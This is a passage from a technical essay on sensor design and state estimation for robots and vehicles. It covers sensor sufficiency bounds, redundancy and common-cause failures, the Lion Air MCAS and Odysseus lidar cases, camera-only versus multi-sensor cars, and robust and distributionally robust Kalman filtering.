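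The same calculation gives the accuracy that an ordinary position sensor would need. An error of up to 10 cm in its readings barely affects the robot's aim from far away, but about 11.5 cm from the centre the resulting error in direction can reach 60 degrees. The sensor is accurate enough for a disc 12 cm in radius, but it cannot guarantee success for one 5 cm in radius, however well it performs over the rest of the plane.

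The answer depends on the plan, and a task may have several. *Every Action-Based Sensor* (McFassel and Shell, 2020) shows that Erdmann's method misses some possible sensors. Its example is a robot that randomly picks one of two winding routes to a goal and keeps to it. The routes pass through regions d and e in opposite orders, so no single measure of progress fits both, since each region would have to be closer to the goal than the other. McFassel and Shell split such a plan into several plans that each have a consistent measure, and derive sensors from those. The designer can then choose among the resulting minimal sensors by cost or reliability.

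### Comparing sensors and finding their limits

A sensor separates two states if it gives different readings for them. If one sensor separates everything that another does, software can reproduce the second sensor's readings from the first's. The drone's range sensor can replace a switch that closes below 5 m, but not the other way round. Neither can replace, or be replaced by, a camera that distinguishes grass from tarmac. LaValle arranged sensors by this relation in what he called a sensor lattice.

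Earlier, *On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots* (O'Kane and LaValle, 2006) compared whole robots, each made up of basic sensing and acting abilities. In *Dominance and equivalence for sensor-based agents* (O'Kane and La Valle, 2007), one agent informally dominates another if it can simulate the other. The ordering is partial, so there may be two robots that cannot simulate each other.

This kind of comparison assumes that the sensor models are right. The range sensor can replace the switch according to its model, but not when fog reflects its pulse. The ordering also doesn't depend on the task. In *Set-labelled filters and sensor transformations*, Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues ask which changes to a robot's sensors would leave its behaviour on a given task intact, and note that few principled methods give a definite answer.

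For some tasks, it is possible to calculate a ceiling on what a sensor allows. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive one that holds for every possible control policy, whether it is a few lines of code or a neural network with billions of parameters. In the simplest case, the robot makes one decision and either succeeds or fails. Let q be its best chance of success without any sensing, and let I be the mutual information between state and reading, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average. The highest possible chance of success is then at most the largest p for which

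p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. Suppose a sensor supplies a tenth of a bit. If the robot would succeed half the time without it, no policy can raise the success rate above 68 per cent. If the robot would succeed nine times in ten without it, the limit is about 99 per cent. A sensor that is too poor for the first task may therefore still be adequate for the second.

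Majumdar and colleagues extend the bound to tasks with several steps. In a standard test problem, a robot is in a row of five squares: two plain squares, the goal, another plain square, and lava. It knows only that it is not in the lava. If it moves left, right, right, it reaches the goal from every possible start. From the square next to the lava, the first move takes it to the goal, where it stays. From either of the first two squares, the two moves to the right take it there.

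The robot earns 1 point for each time step at the goal, 0.1 on a plain square and nothing in the lava. Over five steps this blind plan scores 3.425 on average, and the calculated upper limit for a sensor that gives no information is 3.5. A robot that could see its position would average 4.1, only because it could skip the detour and reach the goal sooner.

In a harder test, a simulated robot has to pick one of ten paths through six randomly placed obstacles, using a noisy depth sensor. If the sensor measures distance along 5 rays, the robot's chance of avoiding a collision is at most 0.79 (a limit calculated at 95 per cent confidence). A neural network using 50 rays achieved about 0.86, so no improvement in software could make the 5-ray sensor match the 50-ray one on this task.

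These limits assume an accurate sensor model. If the real sensor gives the robot less information than the model predicts, the true limit is lower than the calculated one, and the designer may accept a sensor that cannot do the job. Majumdar and colleagues propose, as future work, searching a family of sensor models for the one with the lowest limit.

### Sensing often or remembering more

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from the 1980s that robots should rely on as little modelling as possible. He saw the world as its own best model, always up to date and complete in every detail, so he thought a robot should look at it often instead of consulting a description. His robots linked sensing to action through layers of simple behaviours, without a central map. Brooks also distrusted the labels engineers give to sensors. McFassel and Shell quote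 a remark he made with Maja Matarić: "The data delivered by sensors are not direct descriptions of the world." For example, a so-called wall sensor may only measure an echo.

This approach removes several of the mismatches listed in the first section. A drone without a map cannot rely on an outdated one, and will treat new scaffolding like any other obstacle. A wrong reading affects only the drone's next action, whereas a robot that adds its readings to a map may act on the error for hours.

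The main objection to relying on frequent sensing is that some facts the agent needs can't be sensed when it needs them. A pedestrian who walks behind a parked van disappears from a car's cameras, and a purely reactive car would drive on as if she were not there. Readings also arrive late. At 15 metres a second, a car that takes a fifth of a second to process an image has moved 3 m by the time it can act on it, so it has to predict where things are now. Frequent sensing also doesn't correct a constant bias, because a hundred readings that are all half a metre too long agree with one another.

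A sensible compromise is for the agent to remember only what it cannot currently check, and to make that memory less precise over time. If a hidden pedestrian walks at up to 1.5 metres a second, after two seconds she may be anywhere within 3 metres of where the car last saw her. The car needs to treat that whole area as possibly occupied until its sensors can see into it. This requires a model of how people move, but a crude one is enough if it overestimates how far they can go.

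### Letting the agent decide what to observe

So far the designer has chosen a fixed sensor. An agent may also be able to choose where to look and how closely, as a person does by moving her eyes. *Simultaneous Perception-Action Design via Invariant Finite Belief Sets* (Hibbard, Tanaka and Topcu, 2021) presents a version of this idea called SPADE. The paper cites a measurement in which perception took more than 94 per cent of the computing time in automated driving, although only part of what a vehicle perceives is likely to matter for its current task.

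In SPADE, the agent starts each step with a probability for every state. It chooses a rule for observing, receives an observation, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses an action. The design method selects both the observation rule and the action rule to minimise the expected loss from acting plus a penalty for each unit of information that the observations supply. Without the penalty, the best choice would always be to observe everything.

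An exact solution would need an answer for each of the infinitely many distributions over the states. Hibbard and colleagues therefore allow only observation rules that leave the agent with a distribution from a finite list. The method can then solve a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each distribution on the list, and repeat until the answers converge. A denser list gives a better approximation.

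In a one-step example of such a design, a robot must choose between two doors that are equally likely to be the right one. Choosing the wrong door carries a penalty of 10, and each bit of information the robot gathers carries a penalty of 2. If the robot doesn't look, its expected penalty is 5. A perfect look supplies one bit, for a penalty of 2. The best choice is an imperfect look that is wrong one time in 33. It supplies about 0.8 bits, for a penalty of 1.61, and expected mistakes add 0.30, for a total of 1.91.

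Now suppose the robot's model gives the left-hand door a 99 per cent chance of being right. The expected benefit of looking is too small to justify it, so the robot goes left without looking. If someone has swapped the doors, it will choose the wrong one every time. The calculation assumes that the model is correct, so it leaves out the value of discovering that the model is wrong. A designer who expects the model to have errors can require some looking that the optimisation would reject, for instance at one door in twenty.

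Even when information is free, an agent may do better to use less of it, because the more its actions depend on an estimate, the more they are affected by errors in that estimate. Pacelli and Majumdar (2022), in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*, limit this dependence with differential privacy, a data-protection technique that restricts how much a published result can reveal about any one person. They derive an upper bound on how badly an agent can perform with a faulty estimate, given its performance with a perfect estimate, the size of the errors and the strength of the limit. The drone that descends slowly until its contact switch closes is a simple example of such a design, since its landing speed hardly depends on its height estimate.

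### Redundancy and shared causes

Once the designer knows what the agent must sense, she has to decide how many sensors should measure it. The usual argument for three is that if one fails, the other two can outvote it. Suppose each sensor fails during a mission with probability 0.001, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs of sensors, and both sensors in a given pair fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, so the vote goes wrong in about 3 of every million missions.

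Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as ice, a power fault or a bug in their shared software. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million, compared with the 3 in a million from independent failures. The table compares some ways of improving the suite, in wrong votes per million missions.

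| Suite | From independent failures | From the shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, no shared cause | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Three sensors, 5% of failures shared | 2.7 | 50 | 53 |
| Five sensors, 5% shared | 0.01 | 50 | 50 |
| Three sensors, 1% shared | 2.9 | 10 | 13 |
| Three sensors, each ten times as reliable, 5% shared | 0.03 | 5 | 5 |

Adding two more sensors of the same kind achieves almost nothing. Better sensors help if the improvement also makes the shared cause rarer, as the last row assumes. If a better manufacturing process prevented only the independent failures, the 50 from the shared cause would remain.

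The direction of the sensors' errors also matters. A common voting rule takes the middle of the three readings. If two sensors fail independently, one may read too high and the other too low, which leaves the good reading in the middle. The figure of 3 in a million is therefore somewhat pessimistic. A shared cause is more likely to push all the readings the same way, which makes the middle one wrong too.

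The best protection against one condition degrading every sensor is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles. Fog scatters light, so it degrades both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Radar uses much longer waves, which fog affects far less. *Navigation Doppler Lidar Performance Assessment and Trajectory Reconstruction* describes a lidar for measuring range and speed that NASA flew on the New Shepard suborbital rocket in 2020 and 2021. The rocket's helium environment interfered with the lidar on both flights, and an attempted fix before the second did not work. A second copy of the same lidar would presumably have had the same trouble.

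Sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail together if they share something else. A radar and a camera can lose power together, take their time from the same faulty clock, or send their data through the same software. If a shared mount bends, both may point in the wrong direction and still agree. The designer therefore has to trace each signal from the world to the estimate and look for points where one fault would affect several signals.

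### When two sensors disagree

When two sensors disagree, the agent knows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe, because neither reading has a majority. Averaging doesn't solve this. If one sensor reports an obstacle at 2 m and the other at 10 m, the average of 6 m is consistent with neither reading.

A pair still catches most failures. With the same figures as before, a single sensor misleads the agent in about 1,000 of a million missions. With two sensors, exactly one fails in about 1,900 missions, and the disagreement reveals the failure. Both fail together in about 51, nearly always from the shared cause. The agent is therefore misled much less often, but it is interrupted nearly twice as often as a single sensor would fail. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the agent can do something safe when interrupted.

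When two sensors disagree, other knowledge can sometimes help the agent decide which to trust. The agent can compare both readings with its prediction, although a prediction based on earlier readings from the faulty sensor is not independent of that sensor. It also helps to know how each sensor fails. A depth sensor that sometimes misses objects but seldom detects ones that aren't there is more reliable when it reports an obstacle than when it reports none. If the agent still can't tell which reading is right, the designer can have it act on whichever would do less harm if it were wrong.

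Two sensors can disagree even when both are right. When the drone flies over the parked van, its range sensor's height reading drops by 2 m while a barometer's stays the same, because the range sensor measures the distance to whatever is below and the barometer measures height above the take-off point. The readings contradict each other only if the model treats these two quantities as the same.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of acting on one of two sensors without comparing them. The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose to measure the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. A function called MCAS, which used one vane at a time, automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too large in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

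Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. According to the 2019 final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. A workshop had miscalibrated it during a repair, and mechanics had fitted it to the aircraft the day before the accident. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times, but each time MCAS could repeat its command. They lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

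The right-hand vane was working, and comparing the two would have shown a difference of about 21 degrees, but not which vane was wrong. The design included an alert to tell pilots that the vanes disagreed, but it did not work on this aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display. The investigators also found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to such a malfunction were incorrect, though consistent with industry guidelines. On the previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

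Boeing's revised software compares the vanes' readings and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. Two sensors are enough here because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the system can respond to a disagreement by doing nothing. An automated car at motorway speed can't do that, because even to stop it needs information about its surroundings.

### A backup that never reached the filter

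The Intuitive Machines IM-1 mission had a good backup sensor but could not use it. Its lander, Odysseus, was meant to navigate its descent to the Moon using an inertial measurement unit (which senses acceleration and rotation), a camera system that tracked features on the ground, and a laser altimeter. It also carried NASA's Navigation Doppler Lidar, the type of instrument that had struggled on New Shepard. The navigation filter was meant to use the lidar's velocity readings as a secondary input.

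Before the descent on 22 February 2024, the team discovered that the altimeter was not working. They tried to change the flight software to use the lidar's range and velocity readings instead. Karlgaard and colleagues report that the attempt failed and the lander descended without lidar data, relying on its inertial unit and camera system. It reached the surface but tipped over.

The lidar itself worked well. One of its three beams measured distances of more than 20 km, although the team had expected about 5 km. For the last five minutes and 24 seconds, all three beams returned range and speed without a dropout or an outlier. After the mission, Karlgaard and colleagues used a Kalman filter to combine the recorded lidar data with inertial data and a terrain map, and so reconstructed about the last three minutes of the descent. The lidar readings matched this reconstruction to within about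 5 m and 0.5 metres a second. Because the reconstruction used the lidar data, the match is more a check of consistency than an independent test. It also does not prove that the lander would have stayed upright with the lidar connected.

Odysseus carried a trustworthy spare sensor, but it did not count as a spare measurement in the voting arithmetic because it had no working path to the filter. A backup counts only if its data can reach the estimate and the team has tested that path with the primary sensor switched off. On Lion Air 610, by contrast, an untrustworthy sensor had a direct path to the controls. Engineers could not have found either problem from a list of the sensors on board.

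The lidar data also show that one instrument can supply usefully different measurements. When a beam crossed a crater, the range reading jumped but the velocity reading did not change much, because the instrument measures speed independently of range. A filter that receives both can use the velocity to judge whether the lander moved suddenly or the ground beneath it changed. The drone over the parked van would also benefit from having both measurements.

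### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Majumdar and colleagues begin with a question from the car industry, which is whether a vehicle that has only cameras faces a fundamental limit on how rarely it can crash. Tesla relies on cameras for its automated driving, while Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. The paper does not compute an answer for either company.

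Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when radar or lidar conflicts with the cameras, the car has to choose which data to use. Tesla began leaving radar out of some new cars in 2021. Supporters of this approach also point out that people drive mainly by sight and that road signs, markings and signals are designed to be seen. Waymo argues that different sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. Cameras detect colour and read signs, lidar measures distance by day and night, and radar copes better with rain and fog. Waymo's sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars.

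Musk is right that adding a second sensor creates disagreements, and a car that brakes hard for a false radar echo can cause a collision. But removing the radar doesn't prevent the camera's mistakes, and it takes away one way to detect them. The estimator can instead weight each sensor according to the conditions, giving less weight to cameras in glare and to lidar in heavy fog. This works only if its model of how the sensors degrade is roughly right.

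Asking whether a car's sensors are sufficient frames the dispute better than asking how many it has. In clear daylight, camera images may well separate all the situations a driver has to distinguish, and if so, the remaining errors come from software. In dense fog or blinding sun, a road with a pedestrian on it and an empty road can produce practically the same image. No neural network can then tell them apart from that image, however much data it was trained on. Adding more cameras of the same kind does not help much, because the fog affects them all. A camera-only car can still be safe in such conditions if it detects that it cannot see and slows down in time.

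The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, set out to examine that ability in October 2024, when it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The company's Full Self-Driving software was in use in all four, and one crash killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to show how a car with lidar would have fared on the same roads, and dust and fog also weaken lidar. Investigators would need crash rates for both kinds of car in the same weather and traffic, and a record of how often each slowed down or stopped because it could not see.

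## Estimating without becoming certain of a false answer

A car designed to slow down when visibility is poor needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are. In many vehicles and robots, a Kalman filter or one of its variants provides that measure. The filter calculates uncertainty from the designer's assumptions, so if those assumptions are wrong, the calculated uncertainty can keep shrinking while the estimate gets worse.

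### Where the stated uncertainty comes from

In one dimension, the filter consists of two equations for prediction and three for correction.

x⁻ = x + u

P⁻ = P + Q

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x = x⁻ + K(y − x⁻)

P = (1 − K)P⁻

Here x is the estimate, such as the drone's height, and P is its variance, the square of the stated uncertainty. The commanded movement is u, and Q is the variance of the errors the designer expects in carrying it out. A raised minus sign marks a value predicted before the reading arrives. The reading is y, R is the variance of its assumed noise, and y − x⁻ is the residual. The gain K is the fraction of the residual that the filter adds to its prediction. In the opening example, P⁻ was 0.04 and R was 0.01, which gave a gain of 0.8.

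*Distributionally robust Kalman filtering with volatility uncertainty* (2023) lists the usual assumptions that both kinds of noise follow a bell curve centred on zero and that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step. If these assumptions hold and Q and R are right, no other method has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter.

The reading y appears in only one of the five equations, the one that corrects x. P and K depend on Q, R and the starting value of P, so before the drone takes off, a designer could calculate every uncertainty this filter will report. A reading 10 m from the prediction reduces the stated uncertainty exactly as much as one that matches it.

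Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues (2026), in *WRAP*, measured the consequences on a ground robot whose filter combined satellite positions with inertial measurements. On six outdoor runs, the residuals were typically about a fifth of the size the filter predicted, so the estimate seemed very accurate. But the true position errors were nearly three times as large as predicted. Jang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the satellite positions, which the filter had absorbed into its estimate. Such a bias can arise when signals bounce off buildings.

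### A drone that sinks unnoticed

Suppose the drone hovers and its designer assumes its height is constant, so Q is 0. Its altimeter readings scatter by 1 m, so R is 1. With no other information about the height, the gain at the nth reading is 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far, and the stated uncertainty is 1/√n metres.

In fact the drone descends 1 cm between readings. After 100 readings, the filter's computed uncertainty is 0.1 m. The average is close to the drone's height halfway through the readings, so the estimate is about 0.5 m too high, five times the computed uncertainty. After 400 readings, the computed uncertainty is 0.05 m and the estimate is about 2 m too high, 40 times the computed uncertainty. By then, each new reading moves the estimate by only 1/400 of the residual.

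The simplest fix is to increase the process noise Q, so that the filter's model allows the height to change randomly between steps. If Q is 0.01 (10 cm per step), the gain K stops falling at about 0.095. The estimate then lags behind the sinking drone by d(1 − K)/K, or about 0.1 m, where d is the sink per step. Sensor noise makes the estimate scatter by a further 0.22 m. The filter's calculated uncertainty is 0.31 m, which is now somewhat too large.

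| Assumed movement per step | Gain | Lag behind the drone | Scatter from sensor noise | Claimed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.01 | 1.0 m | 0.07 m | 0.10 m |
| 10 cm | 0.095 | 0.1 m | 0.22 m | 0.31 m |
| 1 m | 0.62 | 0.01 m | 0.67 m | 0.79 m |
| 10 m | 0.99 | under 1 mm | 0.99 m | 1.0 m |

In the first row, the designer has allowed for a movement exactly as large as the real one, yet the estimate is still wrong by ten times the claimed error. Random steps of 1 cm partly cancel and add up to only 10 cm over a hundred readings, while a steady sink of 1 cm per reading adds up to a metre. To cover a steady error with random noise, the designer has to assume noise several times larger than the error. This makes the estimate less accurate when the drone really does hover. In that case, a filter with Q at zero would be within about 5 cm after 400 readings, but the repaired filter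 never gets better than 22 cm.

The repair also fails if the sink is much faster than expected. At 10 cm per reading the lag is nearly a metre, three times the claimed uncertainty.

No setting of Q or R removes a constant sensor bias, such as the half-metre bias in the opening section. Raising Q, the assumed process noise, only makes the estimate settle on the biased readings sooner. To correct the bias, the filter needs a second source of information that doesn't share it.

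### What Bayes' rule converges to when every hypothesis is wrong

The filter that assumed a constant height made no mistake in its reasoning. It applied Bayes' rule exactly, to a set of hypotheses that were all false. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk was the first to investigate what happens to Bayesian belief in this situation as the data accumulate. His theorem of 1966 covers independent readings from a true distribution p and a family of hypotheses f, one for each possible value θ of the unknown quantity. Under certain regularity conditions, belief gathers on the values of θ that minimise

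D(p‖f) = average of log( p(y) / f(y) ) over readings y drawn from p.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which LaValle and colleagues suggested for deciding when a reading is implausible. It appears here because each reading multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Over many readings, the average logarithm of that ratio determines which hypothesis is favoured. The odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, however poorly it fits the readings.

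Suppose a drone hovers at 10 m, but three in ten of its pulses bounce off a bush 2 m tall. The model assumes that every pulse reaches the ground and that readings vary around the true height in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. For a bell curve of fixed width, the height that best fits the readings is their average, here 9.4 m. After 10,000 independent readings, the filter reports 9.4 m give or take 1 cm, although nothing the pulses strike is 9.4 m away. Another 10,000 readings would narrow the margin but leave the estimate near 9.4 m.

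The theorem is harmless when the least bad hypothesis has the right value for whatever the agent acts on. If the altimeter's noise is 2 m instead of the assumed 1 m but still averages zero, the estimate converges to the true height, and the only error is that the stated uncertainty is half what it should be. The theorem is also harmless when the error doesn't change the action, as with a 60 cm error at cruising height.

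*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that when two hypotheses are equally bad, Bayes' rule can assign a very high probability to one of them by chance. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. In more than half of such trials, the odds for one hypothesis over the other will exceed a hundred billion to one.

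When one hypothesis is better than the others, belief usually concentrates on it eventually, though this may take longer than it would with a correct model. The same work cites a case with infinitely many parameters in which belief keeps shifting among bad hypotheses forever. A richer family of hypotheses helps only if it includes one closer to the truth.

### Making the error part of the state

A designer who suspects a particular error can include it in the filter's model. For the sinking drone, she adds a second unknown, b, the change in height at each step, and the prediction becomes x⁻ = x + b. The filter then estimates height and sink rate together, much like fitting a sloping line through the readings.

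This removes the lag. The claimed uncertainty in height is now accurate, but about twice as large (0.2 m after 100 readings and 0.1 m after 400), because the same readings have to determine two numbers.

The filter's estimates stop being accurate if the sink rate changes. Suppose the drone sheds its load after 400 readings and hovers level. By then the filter's uncertainty about the sink rate is within half a millimetre per reading, so it continues to predict a descent. A hundred readings later, its height estimate is about 0.64 m too low, with a stated uncertainty of 9 cm. The designer has moved the overconfidence from the height to the sink rate, and she has to add process noise to the sink rate too, so that the filter gives less weight to old readings.

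For a biased sensor, the extra state is an offset c, and the model of a reading becomes y = x + c + noise. The readings can be used to estimate only the sum of x and c, not each separately. Adding the state is still worthwhile if the designer is realistic about how large the offset might be. If she allows for 0.5 m, the claimed uncertainty in height after 100 readings is 0.51 m instead of 0.1 m, and more readings barely reduce it. Adding 100 readings from a second altimeter without the bias would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.19 m, even if those readings scattered by 2 m.

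The ground robot's navigation filter already worked this way for its inertial sensors. It estimated their biases as extra states, which was possible because comparison with satellite positions showed the drift those biases caused. It had no independent check on the satellite positions themselves.

Some filters try to learn the noise from their own residuals while running. Jang and colleagues tested two such methods on the same robot. Because the residuals were small, both methods cut the satellite receiver's assumed noise to about a tenth of what the receiver reported. Position error rose by 39 per cent with one and 24 per cent with the other. The small residuals were misleading because the filter had kept the bias from showing up in them.

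A neural network that had learned from recorded errors did better. In another test, small quadcopters flew indoors and located themselves by radio signals from fixed anchors, while moving obstacles sometimes blocked the signals. A motion-capture system recorded their true positions. The network trained on some of the flights, then predicted the bias and noise at each moment on 18 others. It reduced the average position error by 19.8 per cent from 0.23 m. Motion capture was in effect the second source, available only in training. With one arrangement of the anchors, the network increased the error from 0.211 to 0.224 m.

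### Limiting the influence of outliers

The bush poses a different problem because most of the readings are right. In an example with ten readings and negligible noise, seven are 10 m and three are 8 m. The Kalman filter's correction minimises a sum of squares, so a residual twice as large counts four times as much. A *robust loss function* grows more slowly for large residuals. The Huber loss of a residual r is r²/2 up to a threshold c and c|r| − c²/2 beyond it. Its slope never exceeds c in magnitude, which limits how much any single reading can shift the estimate. With c = 0.5 m, the estimate improves from the least-squares value of 9.4 m to 9.79 m.

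A truncated loss stops growing altogether beyond the threshold. Distant readings then have no effect on the estimate, and the best estimate is exactly 10 m. But the total loss now has a second local minimum at 8 m, where the three bad readings agree. If a solver starts at 8.3 m, only those three readings affect it, and it converges to 8 m, the top of the bush.

*Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019), by Yang, Carlone and colleagues, offers a way to avoid the wrong valley without a good first guess. It gives every reading a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimises the sum of

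w r² + Φ(w),

where Φ is a penalty for ignoring a reading. The method alternates between two steps. It solves an ordinary weighted least-squares problem with the weights fixed, then updates the weights by a formula with the estimate fixed. A common formula is w = (s/(s + r²))². When s is large, all the weights are close to 1 and the problem has a single valley. The method then lowers s in stages, so that the distant readings gradually lose their influence.

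In the example, the first estimate is the plain average, 9.4 m. If s starts at twice the largest squared residual and shrinks by a factor of 1.4 per round, the next three estimates are 9.63, 9.78 and 9.87 m. When s reaches the square of the half-metre threshold, the estimate is within 1 cm of the truth. Yang, Carlone and colleagues apply the method to larger problems, such as aligning three-dimensional shapes and finding an object's position and orientation from an image.

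The method relies on the good readings outnumbering any group of bad ones that agree. If seven of the ten pulses hit the bush, it reports 8 m with the same confidence. It can't detect a bias shared by every reading, because no reading stands out. It can also reject correct readings. When the drone flies over a parked van, the first readings of the roof look like outliers, and a filter that ignores them (or a gate that discards them) keeps the old height just when an accurate height matters most.

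### Keeping every state that the bounds allow

Set-valued estimation does without probabilities. The designer states limits on the errors, and the filter keeps every state consistent with them. In the notation of LaValle and colleagues, if X is the current set and the agent takes action u and receives reading y, the new set is

F(X, u) ∩ H⁻¹(y).

F(X, u) contains every state the agent could have reached from X, and H⁻¹(y) contains every state that could have produced the reading. In one of their models, a robot on a line moves up to half a unit more or less than commanded, and its sensor errs by up to one unit. If the robot starts between 0 and 1 and is commanded to move one unit right, it must end up between 0.5 and 2.5. A reading of 2.8 allows any position from 1.8 to 3.8, so the robot is between 1.8 and 2.5.

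The set always contains the true state if the limits hold. If they don't, the set may eventually become empty and reveal the mismatch, but the sinking drone shows that this warning can come late. Suppose the filter assumes a constant height and readings within 4 m of the truth, a limit the altimeter breaks about once in 16,000 readings. After 100 readings, the set is typically about 3 m wide and includes the true height. After about 190, the drone has sunk below the set. The set then contains only wrong heights for about another 190 readings before it becomes empty.

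The designer can prevent this by letting the height change by up to 2 cm per step. The true height then stays inside the set, but the set typically remains more than 4 m wide however long the drone flies. The Kalman filter with inflated noise tracks the same height with a reported uncertainty of 0.31 m. The set is wider because it treats a 4 m error as no less likely than a 10 cm one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) likewise criticizes filters of this kind for ignoring what is known about the distribution, and so tending to be too conservative. Set-based filters suit cases where the limits are physical, such as a vehicle's top speed, and where leaving out the true state would be disastrous.

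### Preparing for the worst distribution nearby

Distributionally robust estimation keeps the probabilities but doubts them. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite Horizon* (2024) credits the idea to Kassam and Poor, who applied it to an older type of filter. The designer supplies a *nominal* distribution, her best guess, and a set of distributions around it. The filter then uses the estimator whose error is smallest in the worst case over the set:

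minimise over estimators ψ the maximum over distributions q in the set of E‖x − ψ(y)‖².

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues defined the set for Kalman filtering by *Wasserstein distance*, the root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For two bell curves in one dimension, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A set with a radius of 0.5 m around unbiased sensor noise with a standard deviation of 1 m therefore includes unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 m and a bias of 0.5 m.

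They proved that the best estimator is still a linear correction, so the robust filter is a Kalman filter with a different gain, which can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem. They tested it on a motion model with one wrong coefficient, over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 steps. The robust filter was clearly more accurate than the ordinary one when the coefficient could be far off. When the coefficient varied over time and was only slightly off, the two were about equally accurate. For each test, they reported results for the best of 11 candidate radii, chosen after seeing the results, which a designer could not do in practice.

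The filter is designed for a worst case in which the means keep the values the designer assumed and only the spread and correlations change. It therefore allows for noisier sensors and rougher motion than she assumed, but it doesn't correct a bias. In one dimension, this is equivalent to increasing the assumed noise. If the drone's assumed movement per step is nearly zero and the radius is 10 cm, the worst case is a movement of 10 cm, which gives the second row of the table.

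With several dimensions, the method can put the extra uncertainty in the directions where it would hurt the estimate most, instead of scaling everything up equally. In the quadcopter tests, adding this step to the neural network raised the improvement from 19.8 to 27.4 per cent. Inflating the noise equally in all directions gave 19.5 per cent, no better than the network alone, and the robust step without the network gave 3.9 per cent. On the ground robot, the method reduced the position error by only 4.2 per cent but made the filter much less overconfident. The normalised squared error, which should average 3, fell from 22.7 to 4.0.

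Computation is no longer much of an obstacle. *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filter* (Jang, Hakobyan and Yang, 2025) shows that if the system and its noise do not change over time, a designer can solve one optimisation problem in advance and use a constant gain. Each step then takes as much computation as in an ordinary Kalman filter. WRAP solves a new problem at every reading, which took 0.05 milliseconds for the quadcopters and 2.9 for the ground robot on a small onboard computer.

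The most striking safety figures come from simulation. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved equations of motion and sensing with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. The paper treats the approximation error as further uncertainty and enlarges the radius to cover it. In one test, a simulated robot had to pass an obstacle. It collided in 77 of 100 runs when its filter assumed a quarter of the true variance in its motion and an eighth in its range readings, in 43 with the correct noise figures, and in 1 with the robust filter. Among recorded pedestrians, the collision rates over 50 runs were 100, 100 and 66 per cent, in the same order.

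The robot's controller kept farther from obstacles when the filter's estimated uncertainty was higher. The comparison does not include an ordinary filter with a wider margin, which might have avoided many of the same collisions. The simulated noise also averaged zero, so these trials did not test the effect of bias.

### How large to make the set

A larger set protects against more errors but leaves the filter less to rely on. The last rows of the table show the effect of enlarging the allowance for movement further. At 10 m per step, the gain is 0.99, so the estimate is practically the latest reading and retains almost nothing from earlier ones. If the designer instead raises the allowance for sensor noise from 1 m to 10 m and keeps the movement allowance at 10 cm, the gain falls back to 0.01 and the one-metre lag returns.

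Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an example in which the radius measures distrust of the joint model of state and reading. With a radius of zero, the estimate is 0.91 times the reading. As the radius grows, this factor tends to zero, and the estimate approaches the same value for every reading. By contrast, with sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the estimator in this one-step problem is the same for every radius, so enlarging the set adds no protection.

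An estimate can also be too vague to act on. In the obstacle trials, the controller multiplied the stated uncertainty by 1.645 to get its margin. With an uncertainty of 0.79 m, as in the table's third row, the margin is 1.3 m on each side, and the robot would not go through a doorway 2 m wide.

The ideal radius for an ambiguity set is the smallest at which the set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) approximates it by taking several candidates for the true distribution, finding the smallest radius that would work for each, and using the largest of these radii. The result depends on which candidates the designer thought to include.

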